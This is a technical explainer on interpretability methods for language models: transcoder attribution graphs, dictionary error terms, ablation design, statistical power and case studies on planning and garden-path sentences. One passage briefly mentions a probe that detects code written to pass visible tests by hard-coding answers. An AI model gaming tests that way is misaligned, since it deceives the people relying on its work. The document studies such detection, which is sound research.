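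score = (Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε)ᵀ W (Σⱼ f′ⱼ vⱼ + b + ε′)

The first bracket is the activation at the token that attends, the second is the activation at the token it attends to, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. Multiplying this out gives one term, fᵢ f′ⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ), for each pair of features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight between the features is 0.5, the pair adds 3.0 to the score. The product also includes the error terms, so a missing feature can still affect the score without appearing in any of these pairs.

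For "Aunt Sally", the important attention heads responded partly to features on the "Sally" token that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from only the attention score calculation, in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to features that represent a correct answer on the option with 1945, and changing those features supported this explanation.

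One drawback of the method is the number of feature pairs, since a hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, so the links through MLPs were no longer linear. A high score only partly explains attention, because attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other tokens. A feature that keeps attention away from a wrong answer can be just as important, and finding it still requires manual inspection.

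### Features that matter because they are off

Most graphs include only active features, but sometimes the behaviour depends on a feature being off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives 3.0 from the form of the question and −5.0 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2.0, so it is off and does not appear in the graph. Without the Michael Jordan feature, its input would be 3.0 and the model might decline to answer.

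Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one of them. This works only when the researcher already suspects which contrast matters. Because there are far too many inactive features to include them all, they also suggest searching for those that a single ablation would switch on.

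With TopK dictionaries, a feature may be off only because others scored higher. The public dictionaries for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position, so the 17th-ranked feature has an activation of zero. When zero-ablations in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* changed the active set, newly active features alone accounted for an average of 33–39% of the squared change in activations.

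The same paper proposes a "margin graph", which adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then picks the top 16 again. For zero-ablations on one pair of layers, this lowered the median error in predicting the new activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when the predicted activations were put back into the model, the margin graph predicted the model's choice of verb less accurately than the ordinary graph did. When a feature enters or leaves the top 16, its value changes by a large amount even though the underlying activation changes only a little. So some of the features missing from the ordinary graph help describe the dictionary, but we may learn little about the model by adding them.

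### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can leave out an intermediate step and still reproduce the output exactly. One research team showed this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer tests the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results. Removing the second layer's only neuron leaves the network unable to give the answer.

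The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. In the resulting graph, the inputs lead straight to the answer, and the step that combines the two tests is missing. Ordinary transcoders, trained on each layer, captured that step.

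The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for a feature depends on its activation times the length of all its output vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the results of later steps itself than when later features activate to write them.

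We don't know how often this happens in language models. The team found signs of it in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way showed no such imbalance. The team also studied how Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a common software licence with "sell". Ordinary transcoders had late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and steering with them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and judging by its graph, the model had simply memorised the licence. But nobody knows the true mechanism, so the team can't rule out that the cross-layer transcoder is right.

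Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar difference. When the model had to complete an analogy between capitals and countries, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and these features and the Denmark features influenced each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1, so this mutual influence disappeared from the graph. Merging repeated features is one of the main attractions of cross-layer transcoders because it makes graphs shorter and easier to trace, but they can also merge steps that are distinct.

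### What error nodes carry

The two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use for error nodes can give quite different impressions of the same graph. On the example prompt from earlier, the results were:

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures one step at a time. In both graphs, error nodes supply about a fifth of the input to important nodes on average. The replacement score counts only paths that are free of error nodes all the way back to the prompt, so the losses compound with each step. On the prompt about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the second, the surviving shares are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close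 to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes mostly from shorter paths. Part of that advantage may therefore come from skipping steps.

Neither score shows what the errors contain. A research team investigated this in Gemma-2-2B, using the same agreement sentences and public dictionaries as Marks and colleagues. At the last word before the verb, they found a long chain of error nodes in the residual stream, each influencing the next and leading to a feature for plural subjects in layer 18. They suspected that the errors held intermediate steps in computing that feature.

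To test this, they replaced the errors at that word with their averages in all but the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original activations, keeping the errors ablated. This raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring only the plural feature was not enough. Much of what the errors contribute therefore seems to pass through a few dozen later features, which the model can't compute properly without the errors. But restoring late features that already contain the answer could also hide damage to a separate path that runs only through errors.

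The errors must carry some information about whether the subject is singular or plural, since inserting the errors from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number shifted the model towards the other verb. This counts against the possibility that the errors contain nothing specific and that removing them only puts the model in a state it can't handle.

The effect of the error nodes was also spread across layers. In the first half of the model, ablating the errors in a few neighbouring layers did little harm. Ablating them in eight consecutive layers did much more harm, and more than ablating features with larger total scores. Layers 11 to 18 mattered most. Someone who tested the error nodes one at a time could easily conclude that none of them was important.

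The team also found that average faithfulness can hide prompts on which a circuit fails. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it takes extreme values when the full model's metric is close to the baseline. They therefore kept only prompts with a logit difference above 4, about a third of the total. Average faithfulness for a circuit of roughly 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on most of the others, so it was missing most of what the model used on them.

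### Whether larger dictionaries remove the error

Larger dictionaries do have smaller errors, but the improvement slows down. The largest study of this so far is by Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, who analysed 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They start from an earlier formula for the reconstruction error L of a dictionary with n features, k of which are active at a time:

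L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate that depends on α. The second, B, is a floor that does not depend on n. Doubling the dictionary would reduce the first term by 19% if α were 0.3, but by only 7% if α were 0.1.

Earlier research had fitted this formula at a single layer of a GPT-4 model. Zaher and colleagues found that α differs between layers, and that the shape of the activations predicts these differences better than depth alone. Two properties of that shape matter in particular. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the activations vary locally, and curvature is how far they bend away from a flat surface. In experiments with 150 artificial shapes, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

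To see why curved shapes are difficult, suppose the model represents the days of the week as points on a circle and only one feature may be active at a time. With 8 evenly spaced features, the worst-placed point is 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, and the feature misses sin²(22.5°), or 15%, of its squared length. With 16 features this falls to 4%, and with 32 to 1%. Halving the spacing takes twice as many features on a circle, but about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many on a shape with ten independent directions. The extra features are also fragments of one concept, so reducing the error this way splits the concept further.

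The error in this example can become as small as we like, so curvature alone does not prove that there is a floor. Shi and colleagues make the same point about published estimates of B, noting that a fitted constant describes how the curve continues beyond the tested sizes and that another method might still do better. The new data can't settle the question either, because most layers shared only two dictionary sizes, too few to separate a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could therefore fit a floor at only six layers per model.

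They also cite evidence that part of the error does not consist of missing features. In the middle layers of the same models, the part of the error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict stayed about the same size while dictionaries grew tenfold. The dictionary itself may introduce this part, and a larger dictionary of the same kind might not reduce it.

A graph with smaller errors doesn't necessarily predict the effects of interventions more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. The differences grew with each layer, and replacement models with larger dictionaries were slightly less accurate about the direction of the change and considerably less accurate about its size.

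### Units without an error term

Using the model's own neurons avoids the error term, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement without using a dictionary. Their method also worked without paired sentences to compare. To map connections, they started from the 1,000 most important neurons and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

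They then used neurons to study how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying the activations of a group by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed most answers from the capital to the state.

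A graph can have no remainder and still not explain the behavior. If feature 1's contribution of 2.0 comes from 20 neurons that each add 0.1, the graph includes all of it, but possibly none of the neurons has a label that mentions plurals. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. They also compute the edges with the attention patterns held fixed, so their graphs leave out the same causes as the transcoder graphs do.

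The other approach is to train a model that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The circuits consist of the model's own units and weights, and the researchers set every unit outside a circuit to its average value.

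Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
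2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

Here the circuit includes the reason for the attention pattern, whereas attribution graphs leave it out. Another model counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. From this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

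The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, even though Gao and colleagues had chosen circuits that looked simple. In more complex tasks, some nodes still served several unrelated functions.

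To study existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its features, so whatever it fails to translate is again an error term.

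## Telling a missing feature from an unimportant one

Suppose a researcher zeroes a feature for plural subjects and the logit difference stays at 4.0. The feature may be unimportant. But it may also have been off, the metric may have been too coarse to show a change, or another part of the model may have made up for the loss. It's also possible that the model represents the plural in a way the dictionary missed. Further experiments can separate these explanations, and it makes sense to run the cheapest ones first:

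| Question | Answer | What becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the feature active at the edited positions? | No | The edit changed nothing, so it tested nothing |
| 2. Could this edit have moved this metric? | No | The feature may matter, but the experiment couldn't show it |
| 3. Does replacing the whole activation at the site have an effect? | No | The site doesn't matter here, or something elsewhere makes up for it |
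| 4. If it does, does replacing only the error term have an effect? | Yes | The dictionary is missing a feature |
| 5. Does ablating the feature along with others do more than ablating the others alone? | Yes | The feature matters, but others can replace it |
| 6. Does a direction from labelled examples, a larger dictionary or another training seed have an effect? | Yes | The model uses the concept, but the first dictionary missed it |

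### Was the feature active?

Because zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, the researcher should first check how often the feature was active at the edited positions.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this check on a small artificial network that stores 32 known features in 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries on the network, one good and one deliberately poor, and paired each of the 22 true features with the dictionary feature closest to it in direction. In the poor dictionary, ablating the paired feature had exactly zero effect in 17 cases. In all 17, the paired feature was not active in any of 500 samples that contained the true feature.

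The abstract counts all 17 as close matches, with a cosine of at least 0.90, but the main text identifies only one that meets this threshold. When Bal retrained both dictionaries, 3 of 18 close matches in the poor dictionary and 2 of 22 in the good one were never active when they should have been.

The two failures in the good dictionary had cosines above 0.999. In each case, two true features pointed in opposite directions, and the dictionary used a single feature for both. Its activation can't be negative, so it was on for one true feature and off for the other, and zeroing it had no effect on the second. But giving it a negative activation raised the network's output for the second true feature by 310 times the average change in the other outputs in one pair, and by 203 times in the other pair. So when a feature is off, clamping it to positive and negative values can show whether later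 layers respond to its direction, but not whether the model uses that direction on the prompts in question.

Bal also tried to find features for 83 concepts in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 concepts had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was never active when its concept was present. The same feature was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. We may therefore learn nothing about a concept by ablating the feature closest to it.

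### Could the edit have moved the metric?

An intervention may show no effect because the edit went in the wrong direction. Bal's first steering code always raised the activation of the paired feature. In one test case, that feature pointed away from the true one, so raising it pushed the network's output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0. Correcting the sign made it positive.

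An effect of exactly zero is suspicious, because almost any real change to an activation moves the output at least slightly. An exact zero usually means the feature was off, something blocked the change before it reached the output, or the code never applied the edit.

The metric can also be too coarse to show a feature's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested Gemma-2-9B on factual statements that it was told to label "True" or "False" incorrectly. Ablating 16 features changed the answer on 8.1% of 840 statements, but on none of the 70 statements that assigned animals to classes. The researchers suggest that the model may have favored its answers to these so strongly that a small ablation couldn't change them. In that case, the logit difference between "True" and "False" would still have moved.

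Even with a good metric, the number of prompts limits what an experiment can detect. If an edit's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation s, its average over n prompts has a standard error of s/√n. The experiment then has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of

2.8 × s/√n

at the usual 5% significance level. With s = 1.0 and 100 prompts, this comes to 0.28. Such an experiment would miss feature 2 in the running example, whose effect is 0.2, about half of the time. With 400 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14.

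### Does anything at the site matter?

The next test is to replace the whole activation at the site, for example by running the model on "The teachers" with the activation from "The teacher". This test doesn't use a dictionary, so a missing feature can't explain a null result.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers gave several models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained a probe to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6–0.7 in every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and to any different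 animal less than 30% of the time.

The last token therefore had little influence on the choice of animal, even though a probe could decode the choice from it. The model may still have selected an animal early, since the patch left the earlier tokens unchanged and the model could have used information from them.

If replacing the whole activation has an effect, the researcher can measure how much of that effect comes from the error term. In the version of the running example where the dictionary never learned feature 1, the whole site contributes 4.0 and the error term 3.8, so nearly all the effect comes from something the dictionary missed.

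Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use a complementary test, which removes everything the dictionary captured and keeps only the error. If â is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation a, they replace a with

average of a over the prompts + (a − â)

If the dictionary captured what the model needs for the task, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average alone. They score the result as

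necessity = 1 − |m(average + error) − m(average)| / |m(intact) − m(average)|

where each m is an average logit difference. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.3, and using only the average reduces it to 0.3. If adding the error term brings it back to just 0.6, the necessity score is 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9. If it brings it back to 2.4, the score is 0.3, and the error term contains most of what the model needs.

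An error term can make an ablation look ineffective even when the researcher has chosen the right features. *Decodability is Not Causality* includes a test on a probe that detects code written to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The dictionary's reconstruction kept only 26% of the signal the probe relied on, leaving 74% in the error term. Ablating 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's verdicts when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the real activation. This test measured the probe's verdicts, not the model's behaviour, but the same thing could happen with a logit difference.

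A small effect from the error term doesn't rule out a missing feature in the dictionary. With feature absorption, for example, the "teachers" feature carries the plural information, so that information isn't in the error term. If the site matters and the error term doesn't, some combination of the dictionary's features must carry the information. One way to find that combination is to patch all the features that differ between the two prompts, then narrow the set down.

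### Does ablating features together have an effect?

Ablating features together can reveal that one replaces another, and holding later components at their original outputs can reveal self-repair. But ablating more features doesn't always have a larger effect. In the True/False experiment, ablating the 96 highest-ranked features of one set changed 31% of the answers, while ablating all 126 changed only 10%. The average logit difference in favour of "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then rose to 1.87, because the last 30 features had been lowering it. A researcher who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effect of the first 96, so it's worth ablating the features in steps and plotting the result.

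### Looking for the concept in another way

If the dictionary seems to have missed something, a researcher who knows which concept to look for can construct a direction for it from labelled examples. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small with the familiar kind of prompt about Mary and John. They labelled each prompt with three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value of an attribute, they calculated

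direction for a value = average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts

To change "Mary" to "John", they subtracted the direction for "Mary" and added the one for "John". They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a prompt containing the new name.

They compared these supervised directions with SAEs at the same sites. Standard SAEs trained only on sentences of this type did well on both the necessity test and the sufficiency test, which checks whether the reconstruction is enough for the task, while those trained on general text did poorly on both. When edits could only remove one feature and add another, newer types of SAE trained on the task sentences came close to the supervised directions. Standard SAEs trained on the same sentences did markedly worse, and those trained on general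 text did worse still.

The supervised directions show that these sites contain the information and that the model uses it. If a feature from a general-text SAE had no effect there, the dictionary would be the likely cause. But this case is favourable, because earlier research had already identified which attributes the model uses and the prompts all follow a template. A supervised direction for the wrong concept could have no effect even if the site contained a lot of useful information.

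A direction that predicts a concept well still needs testing by intervention. The True/False experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* started from a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers ranked the dictionary's features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and by the gradient of the logit difference. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. They then removed the probe's whole direction and several sets of 16 features, and counted how often the model's answer changed:

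| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe's direction removed more than twice as much of the activation's length as ablating the 16 that ranked high on both lists, but changed about half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. When the researchers instead chose the 16 features whose activations contributed most to the probe's reading, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. So even if ablating the features most aligned with a probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use the concept.

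Without labels, the researcher can try a larger dictionary or one trained from another random seed. If a feature in the new dictionary has an effect where the old one had none, the old dictionary missed something. If no feature in the new dictionary has an effect either, the result is less conclusive, because both dictionaries were trained to reconstruct common patterns and may have the same gaps. In the induction experiment, individual features didn't match across seeds, so it's better to look for a feature with a similar effect than for one with the same direction.

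### When "unimportant" is justified

We can conclude that a feature is unimportant at the tested positions and on the tested prompts if it was active there, the edit and the metric were suitable, and neither joint ablation nor blocking self-repair revealed an effect. The concept may still be important, because the model might represent it with other features or in the error term.

A researcher can call the concept unimportant only if replacing the whole activation also has no effect. The experiment must also have been able to detect an effect of a stated size, preferably one chosen in advance, and the researcher must have checked that no other part of the model compensated for the change.

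For example, replacing the activation might change the logit difference by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and the result might be similar with later components held at their original outputs. If the researcher had decided beforehand that effects below 0.1 don't matter, they could justifiably call that site unimportant. A wide interval that includes zero, such as −0.8 to 0.9, wouldn't justify this. It would also help to show that the same code and prompts can detect a known effect.

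### Planning ahead for a word

The main experiments in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* test whether models select a word before they output it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it has already selected "accountant". The experiments used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, and 458 prompts, 105 of which required "an". In the largest model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" activate features for outputting "a" or "an", which raise the logit for "an".

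The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either directly promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where the model chose the right article and multiplied them by 5 where it chose the wrong one. On the prompts that required "an", zeroing lowered the probability of the right article and multiplying raised it sharply. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help.

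On the prompts that required "a", both edits had almost no effect, even though these prompts had about as many active planning features as the others. The researchers argue that "a" is the default, so the model needs a planned word only when it has to depart from that default. This is plausible, but they measured the probability of the right article, which can barely change if it's already close to 1. The logit difference between "a" and "an" would be a better test of whether the features do nothing on these prompts.

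Two kinds of intervention also tested how the planning features influence the article. A full-effect intervention changes a feature and recomputes everything after it. A direct-effect intervention makes the same change but holds the later features at their original values, so the change can't reach the output through them.

Suppose the "accountant" feature directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "an" and "a", and a later MLP takes the feature as input and adds another 3.0. Zeroing the feature lowers the logit difference by 1.0 if we hold the MLP's output fixed, and by 4.0 if we let it change. The extra 3.0 passes through the MLP. If the transcoder features listed for that MLP account for only 1.0 of it, the other 2.0 must pass through something the transcoder missed.

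In the real experiment, the direct effects were much weaker. Zeroing did less harm, and multiplying by 5 hurt the model as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to be indirect, as we would expect if it passes through the "a" and "an" features in the graph. Those features were visible, so this result alone isn't evidence that the transcoders missed anything.

A smaller experiment in Chinese suggests that a graph can lack a feature that matters to the model's output. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word. The graphs contained features for the coming noun, such as "bird", and for measure words in general, but often none for the specific measure word the model was about to produce.

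For every pair of sentences, the researchers then weakened the planning features of one and added those of the other, and counted how often the model switched to the expected measure word. With full effects, the success rate rose from 20% to 52.2% as the models got larger, and it was about half as high with direct effects only. They reason that if full-effect interventions work where direct ones fail, later MLPs must contain intermediate features, even if the transcoders missed them.

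The logic is sound when the direct effect is close to zero, but here it was half as large as the full effect. The researchers suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly. For the rest, the gap does show that an indirect route exists, but there are at least two other explanations for why the graph doesn't show it:

- The route may run through attention. If the direct-effect runs also fixed where the model attends and the full-effect runs didn't, part of the gap comes from changes in attention and not from missing MLP features. The description of the experiment doesn't settle this.
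- The transcoders may have captured the route in features with unhelpful labels. Several features for "any measure word", each active to a different degree, could together select a particular one.

One could test both by fixing the attention patterns in all runs, holding every later transcoder feature at its original value, and letting only the error terms respond to the edit. If the measure word still changed more often than with the direct effect alone, the route would have to pass through something the transcoders missed. The sample is also small, with only 90 ordered pairs from ten sentences, and the pairs aren't independent of one another.

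In the study's Spanish task, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and interventions on planning features had little effect. The researchers attribute this to how few such features were active, which left little to edit. The result doesn't show that the models ignore the coming noun, because the transcoders may have missed the relevant features.

The other result comes from prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because one dog remains. Features for the planned number were common when the answer was 1, less common when it was 2 or 3, and less common still for larger numbers. The researchers say it's unclear whether the models lack features for larger numbers or the transcoders missed them. They could investigate this without a dictionary by swapping whole activations between prompts whose answers are, say, 4 and 7,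 and checking which number the model then gives.

### Questions about garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence first suggests one structure but turns out to have another. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the boy first seems to have done the feeding, but "smiled" shows that he was fed. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) asked whether a model answers questions about such a sentence using the same features it first used to work out the structure.

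The study began with unfinished sentences that can continue in two ways. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is ambiguous in a similar way. For each type of sentence, the researchers built a feature circuit for the difference in probability between the two continuations. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits had 182 features for the "signed" type and 179 for the "knew" type. Some of these features detect subjects and objects. Changing them reversed the model's preference, but changing random features didn't.

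Next, they gave Gemma complete sentences, each with one question whose answer was "Yes" and one whose answer was "No". Gemma answered 70.9% of the questions correctly for the "signed" type and 83.3% for the "knew" type. They built new circuits for these answers and compared them with the old ones. Of all the features in either the old or the new circuit, 0.2% appeared in both for the "signed" type and 0% for the "knew" type. The most important features in the new circuits had nothing to do with sentence structure, and many simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

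They also ablated the ten features that most supported each reading and measured accuracy again. The table includes features from a third type of sentence, like the one about the boy and the chicken:

| Features ablated | Accuracy, "signed" type | Accuracy, "knew" type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 83.3% |
| Same type, supporting the garden-path reading | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Same type, supporting the correct reading | 70.9% | 83.3% |
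| Third type, supporting the garden-path reading | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Third type, supporting the correct reading | 60.4% | 83.3% |

Changing the subject and object detectors also had little effect on the answers. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its first analysis of the sentence nor builds a new syntactic one, although they can't definitively rule out that it builds a new one.

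Editing the same groups of features had changed the model's preference in the unfinished sentences, which is fairly good evidence that the edits weren't generally too weak or in the wrong direction. The features were probably also active in the question prompts, since these contain the same kind of sentence, but the paper gives no figures for this.

The experiment was not very sensitive, however. Each type had 24 sentences and two questions per sentence, so one answer changes accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The largest change in the table, from 70.9% to 60.4%, is a net loss of five answers. (The text calls this an increase, but the reported accuracies show a drop.) Even if exactly five answers changed, all for the worse, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. This change and the rise to 79.2% are both in the direction we would expect if the model used these features. But ablating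 features that support the correct reading of the "knew" type raised accuracy on the "signed" type by two answers, which is the wrong direction. The difference in probability between "Yes" and "No" would have been more informative than accuracy.

The lack of overlap between the circuits may be partly due to the metric. For the question circuits, Hanna and Mueller used the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", regardless of which answer was correct. A feature that helps the model understand the sentence should push towards "Yes" on one question and towards "No" on the other. If they averaged the scores over both questions, such a feature's scores would largely cancel out, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would score highly. Using the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one would avoid this problem. Another sign that the question circuits are incomplete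 is that they contain almost none of the original circuits' many features for detecting individual words, even though the model has to read many of the same words to answer the questions.

The circuits may also be missing features. The original Gemma circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.23 for the "signed" type and 0.07 for the "knew" type, so they left out most of what the model used even for the unfinished sentences. Hanna and Mueller estimate that a faithfulness near 1 would take thousands of features. The experiments on the questions didn't replace whole activations, test the error terms or check for compensation. So they support the claim that a handful of known syntactic features have little influence on the answers, but not the broader claim that the model answers without using its analysis of the sentence.

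A whole-site test could help decide between the two. Hanna and Mueller already have unambiguous versions of their sentences, such as "After the politician arrived the bill", with the same number of tokens as the originals. One could copy the activations at "the bill" in every layer from this version into the version with "signed", then ask the model whether the politician signed the bill. If the answer barely changed on a sensitive metric, and later tokens didn't make up for the swap, there would be good reason to think that the model doesn't rely on its first analysis. If the answer did change, the model would be using something at those tokens that the ablated features didn't capture.

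## What a successful intervention does and does not show

Zeroing feature 1 in the running example lowers the logit difference after "The teachers" from 4.0 to 2.0. If zeroing matched control features has much smaller effects, we have learned that this edit changes this output on these prompts. But researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that the model needs the feature, that the feature represents plural subjects, or that the model works this way without the edit. These conclusions need different evidence, so an experiment can support one and leave the others open.

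### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the model can't produce the behaviour without it. Feature 1 isn't necessary, because the model still prefers "are" after the ablation. Most successful ablations show only that a feature contributes to the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues consider strict necessity too narrow a standard, since several mechanisms often work in parallel, and each can be important even if the model could produce the behaviour without it.

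For whole circuits, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a graded score:

necessity = (accuracy with a control set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

The control is a random set with the same number of nodes. If the model scores 90% intact, 80% with the control ablated and 35% with the circuit ablated, necessity is 0.5. (Makelov and colleagues use a different necessity score to test a dictionary.) For feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B, necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 on four of six tasks and close to zero on the other two. The control features only had to have a nonzero attribution score on at least one prompt, so part of the difference between the effects of the two ablations may come from the circuit's features being active more often.

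A feature is sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour, but whether it does nearly always depends on the prompt. For example, the California feature makes a model answer "Sacramento" only when the prompt calls for a capital. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated. Faithfulness measures this with activations in the rest of the model set to their averages, which is a less strict test than setting them to zero.

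*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter version on GPT-2 small, with the prompts about Mary and John. Its circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs, not sparse features. One circuit had three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit ranked the right name higher on 86.7% of prompts. In the intact model, cutting any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none of them was necessary. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. A single cut should already break a chain, so the connections probably matter through other routes as well.

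Even this circuit may not show how the model finds the name. Earlier research found that head 7 in layer 10 is one of two heads that lower the logit of the right answer. It could plausibly still produce that answer alone, because with nothing to direct its attention, it would attend about equally to all earlier tokens and lower the logit of every name among them. The logit of the name that occurs twice would fall more, so the other name would end up with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a mechanism that opposes that answer in the intact model.

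### Whether the label is right

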